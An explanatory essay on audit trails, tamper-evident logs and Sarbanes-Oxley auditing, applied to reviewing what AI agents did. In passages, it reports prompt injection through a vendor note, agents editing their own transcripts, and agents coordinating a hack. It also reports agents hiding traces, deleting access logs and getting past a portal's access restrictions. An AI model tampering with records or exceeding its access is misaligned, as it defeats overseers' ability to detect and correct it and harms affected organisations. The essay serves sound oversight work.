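# Audit trails and tamper-evident logs for reviewing what AI agents did

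## What an audit trail is and what it can show

An audit trail is a time-ordered record from which another person can reconstruct who did what, when and under whose authority. Bookkeepers and computer administrators kept such records long before AI. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its glossary entry *audit trail* that the record must be detailed enough to reconstruct and examine the whole sequence of events around an operation, from its beginning to its result. Audit trails have become more important with AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to act over many steps, for example to send email or run commands. Often nobody watches those steps as they happen, so anyone who later wants to know what the agent did depends on records.

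This example is adapted from one that Zhao (2026) constructed for teaching in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. A firm gives an agent access to a client's folder. The agent summarises the papers in it and emails documents to people outside the firm. The firm states that a person approves every external email. In March 2026 the agent sends several emails, including one to a press address after somebody confirms it in the agent's chat window. A month later, the client asks whether a person approved them all.

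The model requests an action, such as sending an email, by producing text called a tool call, and a second piece of software, the harness, carries it out. The harness also runs the agent and passes it information. It usually writes the transcript too, the full record of one run: the inputs, the tool calls, their results and any reasoning the model wrote while working out what to do (its chain of thought). Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen frameworks for building agents and found that in every one, only the harness wrote this record.

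A transcript is raw material for an audit trail, but it may not be enough to answer the client's question. It may show that the agent called the email tool at a certain minute and that someone clicked "confirm" just before. Other records are needed to establish whether that person had the authority to approve and whether the approval covered that particular attachment. The most useful of these is an independent record, which is a record of the same event made by a system that neither the agent nor its harness controls, such as the firm's mail server. Even a full set of records would not show what the person who clicked had understood, since a logged click, as Zhao points out, is no evidence of that.

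### Why look afterwards at all

Accountants distinguish preventive controls, which aim to stop errors or fraud from occurring, from detective controls, which aim to find errors or fraud that have already occurred. *AS 2201*, a standard under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, defines both kinds. In the example, holding each email until a person approves it is a preventive control, and reviewing the March emails in April is a detective one.

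Prevention has an advantage over later review because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. In *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office tells federal managers to prioritize preventive controls. Later review is therefore justified only if it catches things that a check at the moment of action misses.

An audit trail can show misconduct that is not evident from any single action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes local violations, which are evident from the proposed action alone, such as an email to a forbidden recipient, from cumulative violations, which become evident only when the action is related to earlier steps. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary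 totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. A person who sees only that request has no reason to refuse it, because the tool is permitted, the recipient is on the approved list and the file name is unremarkable.

They tested this on 80 volunteers, who each approved or refused twelve proposed actions, half of them violations. With an ordinary prompt that briefly described the next step, participants approved 55% of the violations. With the exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%, and the median decision took 39 seconds instead of 16. Real reviewers may well do worse, because far fewer than half of the requests they see would be violations. The researchers also built an automatic monitor, which flagged 86.2%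 of cumulative violations when it kept track of earlier steps and 20% when it did not.

These figures support giving a monitor memory of the run, not waiting until the run is over to review it. A live check can use the run's history, as this monitor did in about 24 milliseconds per check, but it cannot use events that have not happened yet. This limit matters most for patterns that build up over many runs. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) gives the example of a user who asks Anthropic's model Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. The early clicks look the same in both cases, so any live check has to let them pass until a pattern emerges. Misconduct can also spread across agents. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models,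 investigated an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face over several days. One agent's transcript would show only a fragment of that coordination.

Other harms come to light through their outcome. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent reads customer records and emails a document, and the next day the recipient reports that the document disclosed information it should not have. According to *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), some harms leave no trace in the record of what an agent did and show only in the state of the systems it changed, while others show only in the record. A reviewer can examine both after the action, whereas a check made beforehand has only the proposed action and what came before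 it.

The live check may also not have been running, but if the transcripts survive, someone can still run them through a filter later. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, August 2026) reported that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off.

Reviewing an agent after a run is not always better than reviewing it earlier. Nian and colleagues compare three stages. Before deployment, a reviewer can inspect an agent's code and settings but not its behaviour. During a run, a control can monitor and stop live actions, but only those that pass through the system it guards. Afterwards, an investigator can combine evidence from many systems but cannot recreate evidence that nobody captured. The investigation therefore depends heavily on what the firm decided to log before anything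 went wrong.

### Integrity and completeness

If the reviewer finds one external email from March that no person approved, the firm's statement is false. Confirming the statement is much harder, because the reviewer needs an approval for every such email in the log and good reason to believe that the log lists them all.

Zhao gives a short proof that this second requirement cannot be dropped. It compares two versions of March. In the first, the agent sent forty emails, all with approval. In the second, it sent the same forty plus one without approval, which its log omits. The two logs are identical, so any rule applied only to the log must give the same verdict for both versions. "Every email had approval" would be wrong for the second version, and "some email lacked approval" would be wrong for the first. The only sound verdict is that the log is not enough to determine whether every email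 had approval.

What an audit trail can prove depends on its integrity and its completeness, which people often confuse. Integrity means nobody has changed, removed or reordered the recorded entries. Completeness means the record contains everything it should. A log with perfect integrity can still lack a crucial entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent logs, lists integrity among its goals and completeness as an explicit non-goal, because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

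Logs can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue, in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), describes clients who discovered after an incident that they had never logged certain events they believed they were logging. In one variant of the email scenario from Nian and colleagues, the log shows that the agent queried customer records and then sent an email. It omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version, that the agent rewrote the text and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. Every entry is true, but a reader cannot tell whether the email was routine or a successful attempt to get around a rule. Similarly, if a log never stores recipients, a reader cannot tell which emails were external, no matter how many entries it holds.

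A tamper-proof log would be one that nobody could alter. Zhao considers this unachievable, and whoever controls a disk can indeed overwrite or destroy it. A tamper-evident log can still be altered, but a later check can detect the change. Logs that vendors advertise as "tamper-proof" are at most tamper-evident.

### Hashes and signatures

Tamper evidence relies on the hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes. A toy hash could number the letters from a = 1 to z = 26 and start with a total of zero. For each letter in turn, it would multiply the total by 31, add the letter's number and keep only the last three digits. If the log names the recipient of an email as "cole", the total runs 3, 108, 360, 165, and the fingerprint is 165. If someone later changes the name to "cote", the total runs 3, 108, 368, 413. Anyone who noted down 165 beforehand can repeat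 the calculation and see that the name has changed.

The toy hash function has only a thousand possible fingerprints, so a forger could find another name that also gives 165 within a few minutes. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has 2^256 possible fingerprints, a 78-digit number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that share one.

If a log entry's hash is stored next to it, a forger can change the entry, compute a new hash and replace the old one, however long the hash is. A digital signature makes this harder. The signer uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a signature from the hash of the text. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce a new one with that key. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text.

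A tamper-evident log does not show that its text is true. Dai and colleagues showed this with a harness that kept its log as a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. They made the harness leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the log was already false when the harness wrote it, and nobody changed it afterwards.

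Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed. Level 1 is an append-only log, which allows new entries but not deletions. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds signatures. Who holds the keys also matters a great deal, but the scale does not specify this.

### Three parties who might falsify a log

An outside intruder can reach whatever the stolen password or exploited flaw gives access to. This often includes the stored log but not the signing keys, provided the firm keeps those elsewhere. The ordinary techniques work fairly well against such an intruder. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening genetic designs produced by AI agents, uses a hash chain that exposes edits by anyone without administrator's rights. A secret key in the chain also exposes edits by an intruder who can write to the log but does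 not have the key. But an intruder who gains an administrator's account has roughly the same powers as the firm.

The firm that owns the log typically controls the storage, the keys and the program that verifies the chain, so it can rewrite the log from any point onward and recompute every later hash. It can also delete the most recent entries, and the shortened chain will still verify because the opening part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. In the email example, the firm has a motive to do this because it made a promise to its client. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises and logs agents' actions from a separate machine, has the same limit. If a privileged insider rewrites the whole log, the change can be detected only by comparing the log with something stored outside the system. Checkpoints and witnesses make this comparison possible. A checkpoint is a signed summary of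 a log's whole content at one moment, and a witness is an outside party that stores or countersigns checkpoints so that the owner cannot rewrite the log unnoticed. A witness cannot reveal events that the firm chose not to log.

Which records an agent can alter depends on where the harness keeps its files and what the agent's tools can access. *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (Qin, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent running with full access on a user's own computer can often alter its own transcript. Outside experiments, OpenAI's agents tried to cover up their transcripts during the July 2026 incident to score better on a test, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. An agent may also be able to alter records on other people's systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government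 sites*, the forensics firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI agents had deleted access logs on an outside website or made them inaccessible, but could not establish whether they did so to hide anything.

Keeping the log on a separate machine and giving the agent no keys, as *aiAuthZ* does, removes most of the agent's influence over the log. The agent can still mislead a reader without altering any stored entry, because the transcript consists partly of its own words. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* reports experiments in which the wording of the record swayed an AI judge that read it, while a judge that inspected the changed systems did not see that wording.

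### Trust and time

A sound log is of little use if nobody reads it until the damage is done. The detection lag is the time between an action and its discovery. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medicine spending got around the access restrictions of an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. The agency responsible, Services Australia, received notice twelve weeks later, on 10 September, according to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine. The same article describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute in which monitoring detected suspicious traffic and staff contained the incident within an hour.

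More staff will not close that gap everywhere. Sumers and colleagues consider it impractical, given how much AI is now used, for people to read through the traffic that automatic filters have not flagged. The usual solution is a reviewer model, an AI model that reads logs and flags entries for human attention, but it makes errors too. The audit trail's value to the client who asks about the March emails therefore depends on whether the records can be trusted and whether anyone can read them in time.

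## How financial auditors examine past transactions under Sarbanes-Oxley

Listed companies write their own accounts, and investors have to decide whether to believe them. The client who asked about the March emails is in much the same position, because the firm whose promise is in doubt also keeps the records. US rules on how outsiders check company accounts come largely from the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires named executives to vouch for the accounts, and auditors to examine both the figures and the procedures behind them. It also makes tampering with records punishable by prison.

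### What the Act requires

Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. Each states that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material untruth and presents the company's finances fairly. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. They must have told the auditors about significant weaknesses in those controls and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

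Section 404(a) requires management to assess once a year whether its controls over financial reporting work. Under 404(b), the outside auditor tests those controls and reports on management's assessment, a step known as attestation. In 2010, Congress exempted companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands from attestation. In 2012, it also exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years.

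Section 802 created two crimes. Anyone who knowingly alters, destroys, conceals or falsifies a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. This covers acts in contemplation of an investigation, so someone who shreds papers before the first subpoena arrives can still be guilty. The second crime applies to accountants, who must keep their audit papers for five years and face up to ten years in prison if they knowingly and wilfully fail to do so.

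Some of these duties may soon be reduced. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report. Officers of companies that switched would sign two certificates a year instead of four. The proposal was still pending in mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *PCAOB Proposes Update Rules Related To Auditor Comfort Letters* (2026). A separate SEC proposal would exempt many more companies from attestation.

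A firm that runs agents could adopt the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate directly by having a named officer sign a statement that the controls on its agents work. The criminal penalties are harder to apply because the threat of prison deters people, not models. If an agent deleted a log, prosecutors would have to prove what some person knew and intended. Read literally, the duty to disclose fraud also doesn't cover agents, because it concerns only managers and employees.

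### What the accounts assert

To judge whether accounts are true, auditors break them into smaller claims called assertions. The PCAOB lists five kinds in AS 2201, its standard on auditing internal control. Suppose a company records laptops costing $48,000 in its ledger, the master record of its transactions. The company is claiming that the laptops exist and the purchase took place (existence or occurrence), that the amount is right (valuation or allocation), that it owns the laptops (rights and obligations), and that the accounts show them under the proper heading (presentation and disclosure). It is also claiming that the ledger as a whole leaves out no laptop purchases (completeness).

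The direction of a test determines which claim it can check. To test occurrence, an auditor starts from a ledger entry and looks for supporting documents. To test completeness, the auditor starts outside the ledger, for instance with the warehouse's delivery notes, and looks for the matching entries. An auditor who worked only from the ledger to the documents would miss any purchase that the ledger omits.

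This method works just as well for an agent's log. An auditor can test whether logged emails were really sent by picking some from the log and looking for them on the mail server. Picking emails from the server and looking for them in the log tests whether the log is complete, which Zhao proved nobody can establish from the log alone. The claim about rights becomes a question of whether the agent had the authority to act for this client in this matter.

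Auditors' tolerance for small errors is harder to apply to reviews of AI agents. Auditors look for misstatements that are material, meaning large enough to matter to an investor, and AS 2201 does not require them to search for lesser weaknesses. It also allows them to call a control effective even if it sometimes fails. The firm's promise about its external emails allows no failures. The harm from an email also doesn't depend on an amount in a ledger, and one short message to the press can do more damage than a thousand routine ones.

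### Testing the controls

Because auditors do not have time to test everything, they start with the financial statements, move to the accounts where a material misstatement is plausible, and then examine the controls meant to prevent or catch it. The PCAOB recommends walkthroughs, which it says are often the best way to find the weak points. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one transaction from its origin through the company's systems to the financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff, and asks the staff at each important step what the procedure requires.

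A reviewer could trace one of the March emails in the same way, from the user's request through the tool call, the approval screen and the harness to the mail server. Questioning the agent would be less useful than questioning an employee, who can say what she understood the rule to be at the time. A model asked afterwards generates a new answer, which may have little to do with what led to the action.

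The auditor then checks whether the control is well designed and whether it works in practice. Suppose payments above $10,000 need a second approval. The design is poor if the clerk who enters the payment can also give that approval. If the control is well designed, the auditor can test whether it works by asking the clerk, watching an approval, inspecting the signed approvals or repeating the check on the same invoices. AS 2201 ranks these methods in that order, from the weakest evidence to the strongest, and asking alone is never enough. Under the standard, auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control has failed than that it works.

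Software usually makes a control easier to test. An ordinary program applies the same rules to every invoice, and AS 2201 generally rates automated controls as lower risk than manual ones if the controls over the computer system are sound. An AI agent that checks invoices doesn't fit this category, because its decision may change with the wording of an invoice and its supplier may replace the underlying model from one month to the next. An auditor would have to test the agent on many cases, as with a human clerk, and test it again after each change of model.

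Auditors must also vary the timing, number and type of their tests from year to year so that the company's staff cannot predict them. Reviewers of AI agents have the same reason to keep their selection rules secret from the agents and the people who run them.

### Who can alter the ledger

The rule about payments above $10,000 is a control inside one application. It does not protect the company if a clerk can temporarily raise the limit to $100,000 or a database administrator can write a payment straight into the ledger. Auditors therefore examine general computer controls, which govern who can change programs, settings and data, and who approves those changes.

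These controls determine how far an auditor can rely on any electronic record in the system. Ten thousand electronic approvals are good evidence if only two administrators can edit the ledger directly and a log they cannot alter records each edit. But if twenty people share the administrator's password, any of them could have added the approvals later, so the approvals prove very little and the auditor needs other evidence. In amendments published in the *Federal Register* (2024), the PCAOB put more emphasis on these controls as auditors came to analyse more data electronically.

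For an agent, the equivalent questions are who can change its permissions, switch off the approval step or edit the transcript. The agent itself may be able to, as Qin and colleagues found when they gave agents full access to a user's computer. Accountants have long kept bookkeepers away from the controls on the books, and there is little reason to give an agent more freedom.

### How auditors rank evidence

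Under *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, evidence is more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company rather than from inside it, when auditors obtain it directly rather than through someone else, and when it is an original document rather than a copy. The company's own records are more reliable when its controls work.

Together, these rules usually treat outside confirmation as the most reliable evidence, followed by the company's own documents and then management's explanations. To confirm a bank balance, the auditor writes to the bank and receives the reply directly, so that nobody at the company can alter it. The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* page lists third-party confirmation and independent documents among the ways to corroborate what managers say about important matters. When two sources disagree, the auditor has to find out why.

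Electronic documents complicate the ranking. A bank statement is outside evidence, but if the finance department downloads it and emails it to the auditor, someone there could have edited the file. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, auditors must find out where such information came from and how the company handled it. They must then test either the information or the company's controls over it. A PCAOB policy statement (2025) explains this rule. A mail server export raises the same doubt if the firm under review made it.

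An agent's account of its own conduct, including its written reasoning, belongs at the bottom of this ranking with management's explanations. The reasoning is useful for finding leads but is weak proof. The harness's transcript resembles the company's own papers. What counts as outside evidence depends on who is under suspicion. The firm's mail server is independent enough if the firm doubts its agent, but a client who doubts the firm would do better to ask the recipients, because the server is one of the firm's own records.

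### One payment from order to bank statement

In the laptop example, a buyer orders 40 laptops at $1,200 each on 3 March, and a manager approves the order. The warehouse receives and counts them on 12 March. The supplier's invoice for $48,000 arrives on 15 March. An accounts clerk compares it with the order and the delivery note, which is called a three-way match, and the company pays on 30 March. Each of these records can expose a different fraud.

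| Record | Who makes it | Fraud it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Buyer and approving manager | An invoice for something nobody authorised |
| Delivery note | Warehouse | An invoice for goods that never arrived |
| Invoice | Supplier | A price above the agreed one, or a second payment on the same invoice number |
| Change log for suppliers' bank details | Accounting system | A payment diverted to a clerk's own account |
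| Ledger entry | Accounts staff | A cost booked in the wrong year or under the wrong heading |
| Bank statement | Bank | A payment that is missing from the ledger or went to a different account |
| Supplier's reply to the auditor | Supplier | A forged invoice, or a debt that the company left out of its books |

If the warehouse counted in only 30 laptops, comparing the invoice with the delivery note shows that the invoice is $12,000 too high. But the order, delivery note and invoice will all match if a clerk replaces the supplier's bank details with his own. Detecting this fraud requires comparing the account on the bank statement with the supplier's real account.

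The three-way match depends on segregation of duties, which means that different people create each record. A buyer who invents a purchase needs a warehouse clerk to record a false delivery. If the two conspire, the records match, and the auditor has to count the goods to find the fraud. Small companies often have too few staff to separate these jobs, so under AS 2201, auditors should judge whether the alternatives, such as closer supervision by the owner, are good enough.

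Suppose an agent places the order, records the delivery from a courier's message, matches the invoice and makes the payment. The log may show three documents that agree, but they all came from the same agent. Giving the steps to a "buyer agent" and an "approver agent" changes little if both run on the same model, because instructions planted in a supplier's note, like those in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, could mislead both. Agents also lack stable job roles. A company can look up which managers could approve $48,000 last March, because that list changes only a few times a year. An agent may receive different permissions on every run, so the log has to store them alongside each action.

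The laptop count keeps its full value as evidence here, and so do the bank statement and the supplier's reply, because no agent at the company writes those two documents. Separating duties between agents is more meaningful when each agent has its own credentials and limits that another system enforces, or when a person takes one of the steps.

### Journal entries and management override

Senior managers can often get around controls that bind other employees. For example, a finance director can tell an accountant to post an entry, and the accountant may well do it. Auditors call this management override, and they look for it in journal entries, the individual postings that change the ledger. Routine sales and payments create most of these entries automatically, but the suspicious ones tend to be made by hand.

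*AS 2401*, the PCAOB's standard on fraud, describes what fraudulent entries often look like. They may involve accounts that the company seldom uses or come from people who rarely post entries. Many are posted at the end of a reporting period, or after it, with little or no explanation. Some lack account numbers or contain round amounts. An entry of exactly $3,000,000 that the finance director posted two days after the year ended, with the description "adj.", would have several of these characteristics. It could still be legitimate, so the auditor examines the supporting papers. Auditors must test some entries in this way even if the controls over them appear to work.

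Auditors also have to make sure that they are searching all the entries. One common method is to add the year's entries to the opening balance and compare the total with the closing balance. If an account opened the year at $500,000 and the entries add up to an increase of $120,000, it should close at $620,000. If the ledger shows $650,000, entries worth $30,000 are missing from the set. Common failings that PCAOB inspectors found include not testing whether the set was complete and not testing any of the entries that met the auditor's own criteria for fraud, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Releases Audit Focus on Journal Entries* (2025).

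Unlike financial accounts, an agent's log has no balance that must add up. The nearest equivalent is to copy a folder before the run, apply every logged change to the copy, and compare the result with the folder after the run. An unlogged change shows up as a difference unless a later change reversed it. This comparison doesn't work for emails, so a reviewer has to check the mail server's records instead.

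Only some of the warning signs that auditors look for in financial transactions apply to AI agents. Reviewers still have reason to check the use of a tool the agent almost never uses, an action under somebody else's credentials, or a change to the approval settings just before a payment. Round numbers and odd hours mean little for software that runs all night. A blank description is also a poor guide, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost anything. Auditors also look for people acting outside their usual role, but an agent may not have a usual role, since it could buy laptops one day and answer customers the next.

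*AS 2401* also requires auditors to look back at management's past estimates. If managers predicted last year that customers would fail to pay $2 million and the true figure was $5 million, the auditor asks whether the managers tend to favor flattering numbers. A reviewer can check an agent's reports about its own work in the same way. If the agent reported finishing 50 tasks in March, a reviewer in April should be able to tell how many it had finished. The auditor must also ask about the business purpose of any large and unusual transaction, such as a sale made just before year-end and reversed soon after. Similarly, a reviewer can ask how an agent's unusual action related to its task.

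Auditors must also document their own work. Under the PCAOB's documentation standard, AS 1215, an experienced auditor with no connection to the job must be able to tell from the file what the team did, what it found, who did the work and who reviewed it. After a deadline, nobody may delete anything from the file, and every addition must include its date, author and reason. The file is in effect an append-only log, though it relies on rules and penalties rather than hashes. Reviewers of AI agents could adopt this standard almost word for word, and it matters more when the reviewer is also an AI model.

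Annual audits are poorly timed for reviewing AI agents. The largest listed companies have 60 days after the year's end to file their annual report, so a false entry from early January 2026 might go unnoticed until the audit finishes around the end of February 2027, almost fourteen months later. But auditors do some testing during the year and might find it sooner.

### What attestation costs and whether it works

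The main complaint about Sarbanes-Oxley is the cost of section 404, especially the auditor's attestation. The attestation cost is hard to measure because companies don't report it separately from the rest of the audit fee. The US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined the audit fees of 96 companies from 2019 to 2023. In the year a company lost its exemption from attestation, its fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, and then generally levelled off. The sample does not represent all listed companies, but the SEC's 2019 estimate was similar, at $210,000 a year.

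Critics cite larger sums. Ho reports in *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens* that Ann Wagner, chair of a House subcommittee on capital markets, told a hearing in June 2025 that the cost can exceed $1 million a year. That figure is not directly comparable with audit fees, which exclude the time of the company's own staff. A 2013 survey analysed by GAO suggests that auditors' fees make up a little under half of the cost of complying with section 404. By either measure, small companies bear the heavier burden relative to their size.

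The SEC now proposes to require attestation only from companies that have at least $2 billion of publicly held shares and have filed reports for at least five years. According to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), this would exempt 1,596 more companies, about 60% of those that now need attestation. Their managers would still assess the controls each year, and auditors would still audit the accounts. A final rule could come in early 2027, judging by A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objects in a comment letter that Congress meant such relief to help new companies temporarily, while the proposal would make it the permanent default for most companies.

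Substantial research supports attestation. An SEC staff study from 2011 concluded that auditors' testing had generally exposed weaknesses that managers had not disclosed. Other studies that the SEC reviews link poor controls to more corrections of published accounts and to more fraud later. Most of this research is old, much of it from the first years of the Act, and auditors have since learned to consider controls even in audits without attestation.

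GAO also looked at 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts in 2022 and 2023. Of those exempt from attestation, 73% reported ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others. This is weak evidence for attestation because the exempt companies were generally smaller and the comparison leaves out companies that never had to correct their accounts.

The best evidence against attestation comes from 2020, when the SEC exempted some companies with revenue below $100 million. A study of the exemption found no significant decline in the quality of these companies' controls or financial reports. Fewer than 6% of exempt companies bought an attestation anyway in 2024, which suggests that most think it costs more than it is worth to them, although the SEC concedes that they may ignore the benefit to investors in general.

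The 2020 result may not hold for the companies in the new proposal. Many of those exempted in 2020 had little revenue and simple books, and the rule was aimed particularly at biotechnology firms without a product to sell. Of the 1,596 companies that would no longer need an outside auditor's attestation, 964 are in the SEC's current top size class, which starts at $700 million of publicly held shares. These larger companies tend to have more established controls and more analysts watching them, so auditors may find fewer problems. But they also have more transactions that could go wrong, and none of the cost or quality studies above examined what happened when companies of that size became exempt.

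## What later review has caught in companies, and how late

Copying the methods of financial audit for AI agents makes sense only if later review of records finds misconduct, and finds it early enough to matter. The largest study of the question comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The case had to involve a person defrauding their own employer, the investigation had to be over, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who did it. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable, from 143 countries and territories.

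About 90% of these frauds involved stealing or misusing the employer's assets, for example through false invoices, and only 6% involved false financial statements. The median fraud cost $104,000 and ran for 12 months before anyone detected it.

### How frauds come to light

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
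| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Surveillance | 2% | 6 months |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 months |
| Confession | 1% | 14 months |
| Other | 5% | not given |

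External auditors examined the accounts of 83% of the victim organizations but were the first to find the fraud in only 2% of cases. In their defence, they look for errors large enough to matter to investors, and a $100,000 theft from a big company is too small for that. Audits may also deter some people from stealing, but data on detected frauds can't measure that effect.

The 3% for automated monitoring is more worrying for anyone who plans to have software read the logs of AI agents. About half of the victim organizations (49%) monitored their data proactively. Even if every fraud that monitoring exposed happened in that half, it exposed only about 6% of the frauds there. Elsewhere, 82% of organizations used at least one kind of data analysis against fraud, according to ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026). The low share may partly reflect success, because a fraud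 that software stops on the first day is unlikely to be the largest case an examiner can report. Monitoring also exposed the frauds it caught sooner than tips did.

### What delay costs

A third of the frauds came to light within six months, with a median loss of $40,000. The median loss was $100,000 for frauds that lasted seven to twelve months and $1.115 million for the 5% that lasted more than five years. Losses rose partly with time and partly because the longer frauds were more often committed by owners and executives, who typically took $20,700 a month and went undetected for 23 months. Ordinary employees typically took $6,300 a month for eight months. Late discovery also left little to recover, as 56% of the victims got nothing back and only 15% recovered everything.

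These delays would be far worse for AI agents. A clerk who submits one false invoice a month has submitted twelve by the time of a typical discovery, while an agent that wrongly pays one invoice a minute makes twelve wrong payments in twelve minutes. The important measure for an agent is how many actions it takes before somebody checks, so a review that would be prompt for a clerk can be much too late for an agent.

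### How fraudsters hide their tracks

Only 11% of the frauds involved no concealment. Fraudsters altered electronic documents or files in 28% of cases and deleted or withheld them in 17%. Examiners could choose several concealment methods for each case, so these groups overlap.

A tamper-evident log would expose many of the alterations and deletions if the true record had reached the log first. It would not expose the false electronic documents created in 28% of cases or the fictitious transactions entered in the accounting system in 19%. Those records were false from the start, like the invented sentences that Dai and colleagues had a harness write into its log. ACFE's 17% combines deleted records with withheld ones, which are a problem of completeness, so it does not show how much a hash chain could have exposed.

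### What the figures leave out

ACFE has data only on frauds that somebody detected, and each examiner picked the largest. If the best-hidden frauds also last longest, the true median duration is more than 12 months.

The study's comparisons between organizations are weaker still. Organizations that monitored their data had a median loss of $70,000, against $150,000 for the rest, and ACFE lists monitoring among the "most effective" controls. But 58% of organizations with at least 100 employees had such monitoring, compared with only 17% of smaller ones, so the two groups differ in many other ways. ACFE also states that employees with fraud training were more than twice as likely to give a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of the employees who gave tips were trained and 29% were not. But 67% of the organizations trained their employees, so one would expect roughly 71% even if training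 had almost no effect.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud goes undetected by using the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen. After the scandal at its client Enron broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors searched them for the next scandal. The paper compares how often frauds that began before the end of November 2001 then came to light at these companies and at companies with other auditors.

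Suppose the same share p of Andersen's former clients and of other companies committed fraud. A fraud surfaces with probability d in normal times and s under heavy scrutiny. The share of companies with an exposed fraud is then p × d among the other companies and p × s among the former clients. Dividing the first share by the second gives d/s, and because s is at most 1, d is at most d/s. For instance, if frauds surfaced at 1% of the other companies and 3% of the former clients, at most a third of frauds would surface in normal times.

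Their best estimate from the real data is also that one third of frauds surface, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. That share implies that about 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The estimate depends on the definition of fraud. It is 29% for frauds that auditors exposed and 52% for cases in which the SEC took action over a company's accounting. All of these frauds are allegations, because the companies settled and no court established intent.

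The argument depends on Andersen's clients being no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, that would explain some of the extra frauds, and the estimate of hidden fraud would be too high. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier research in which Andersen's clients had to correct their accounts no more often than similar companies did. Their estimate covers companies that mislead investors, so it doesn't show how many thefts by employees are missing from ACFE's figures, but it makes it hard to believe that such figures are anywhere near complete.

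### WorldCom

Andersen also audited WorldCom, a US telecommunications company that collapsed in 2002. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers joined the company's board after the fraud there came to light, and reconstructed the fraud for the board in *Report of Investigation* (2003). They found more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries from 1999 to early 2002.

Most of these entries concerned line costs, the cost of carrying calls and data, which made up about half of WorldCom's expenses. In 1999 and 2000, the finance department lowered the reported costs by about $3.3 billion, mainly by drawing on money set aside for expected bills. When those reserves ran low, the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, had staff record $3.5 billion of line costs as assets. This raised reported profit because a company deducts the cost of an asset over the years it uses the asset, instead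 of all at once. In the second quarter of 2001, a single change of $560 million turned a loss of $401 million into a profit of $159 million.

WorldCom's internal auditors came close to finding this in December 2001. While reviewing capital spending, they received a chart that listed $2.3 billion, about a third of the company's total, under "Corporate". One of them asked what projects this covered. The investigators could not establish what he was told, but the auditors' final report showed only $174 million, with a footnote explaining that the figure excluded line costs, among other things. The auditors were studying how money was spent in the field and treated the chart as background. They also reported partly to Sullivan, and one employee recalled that they did not want to be seen digging in his "backyard".

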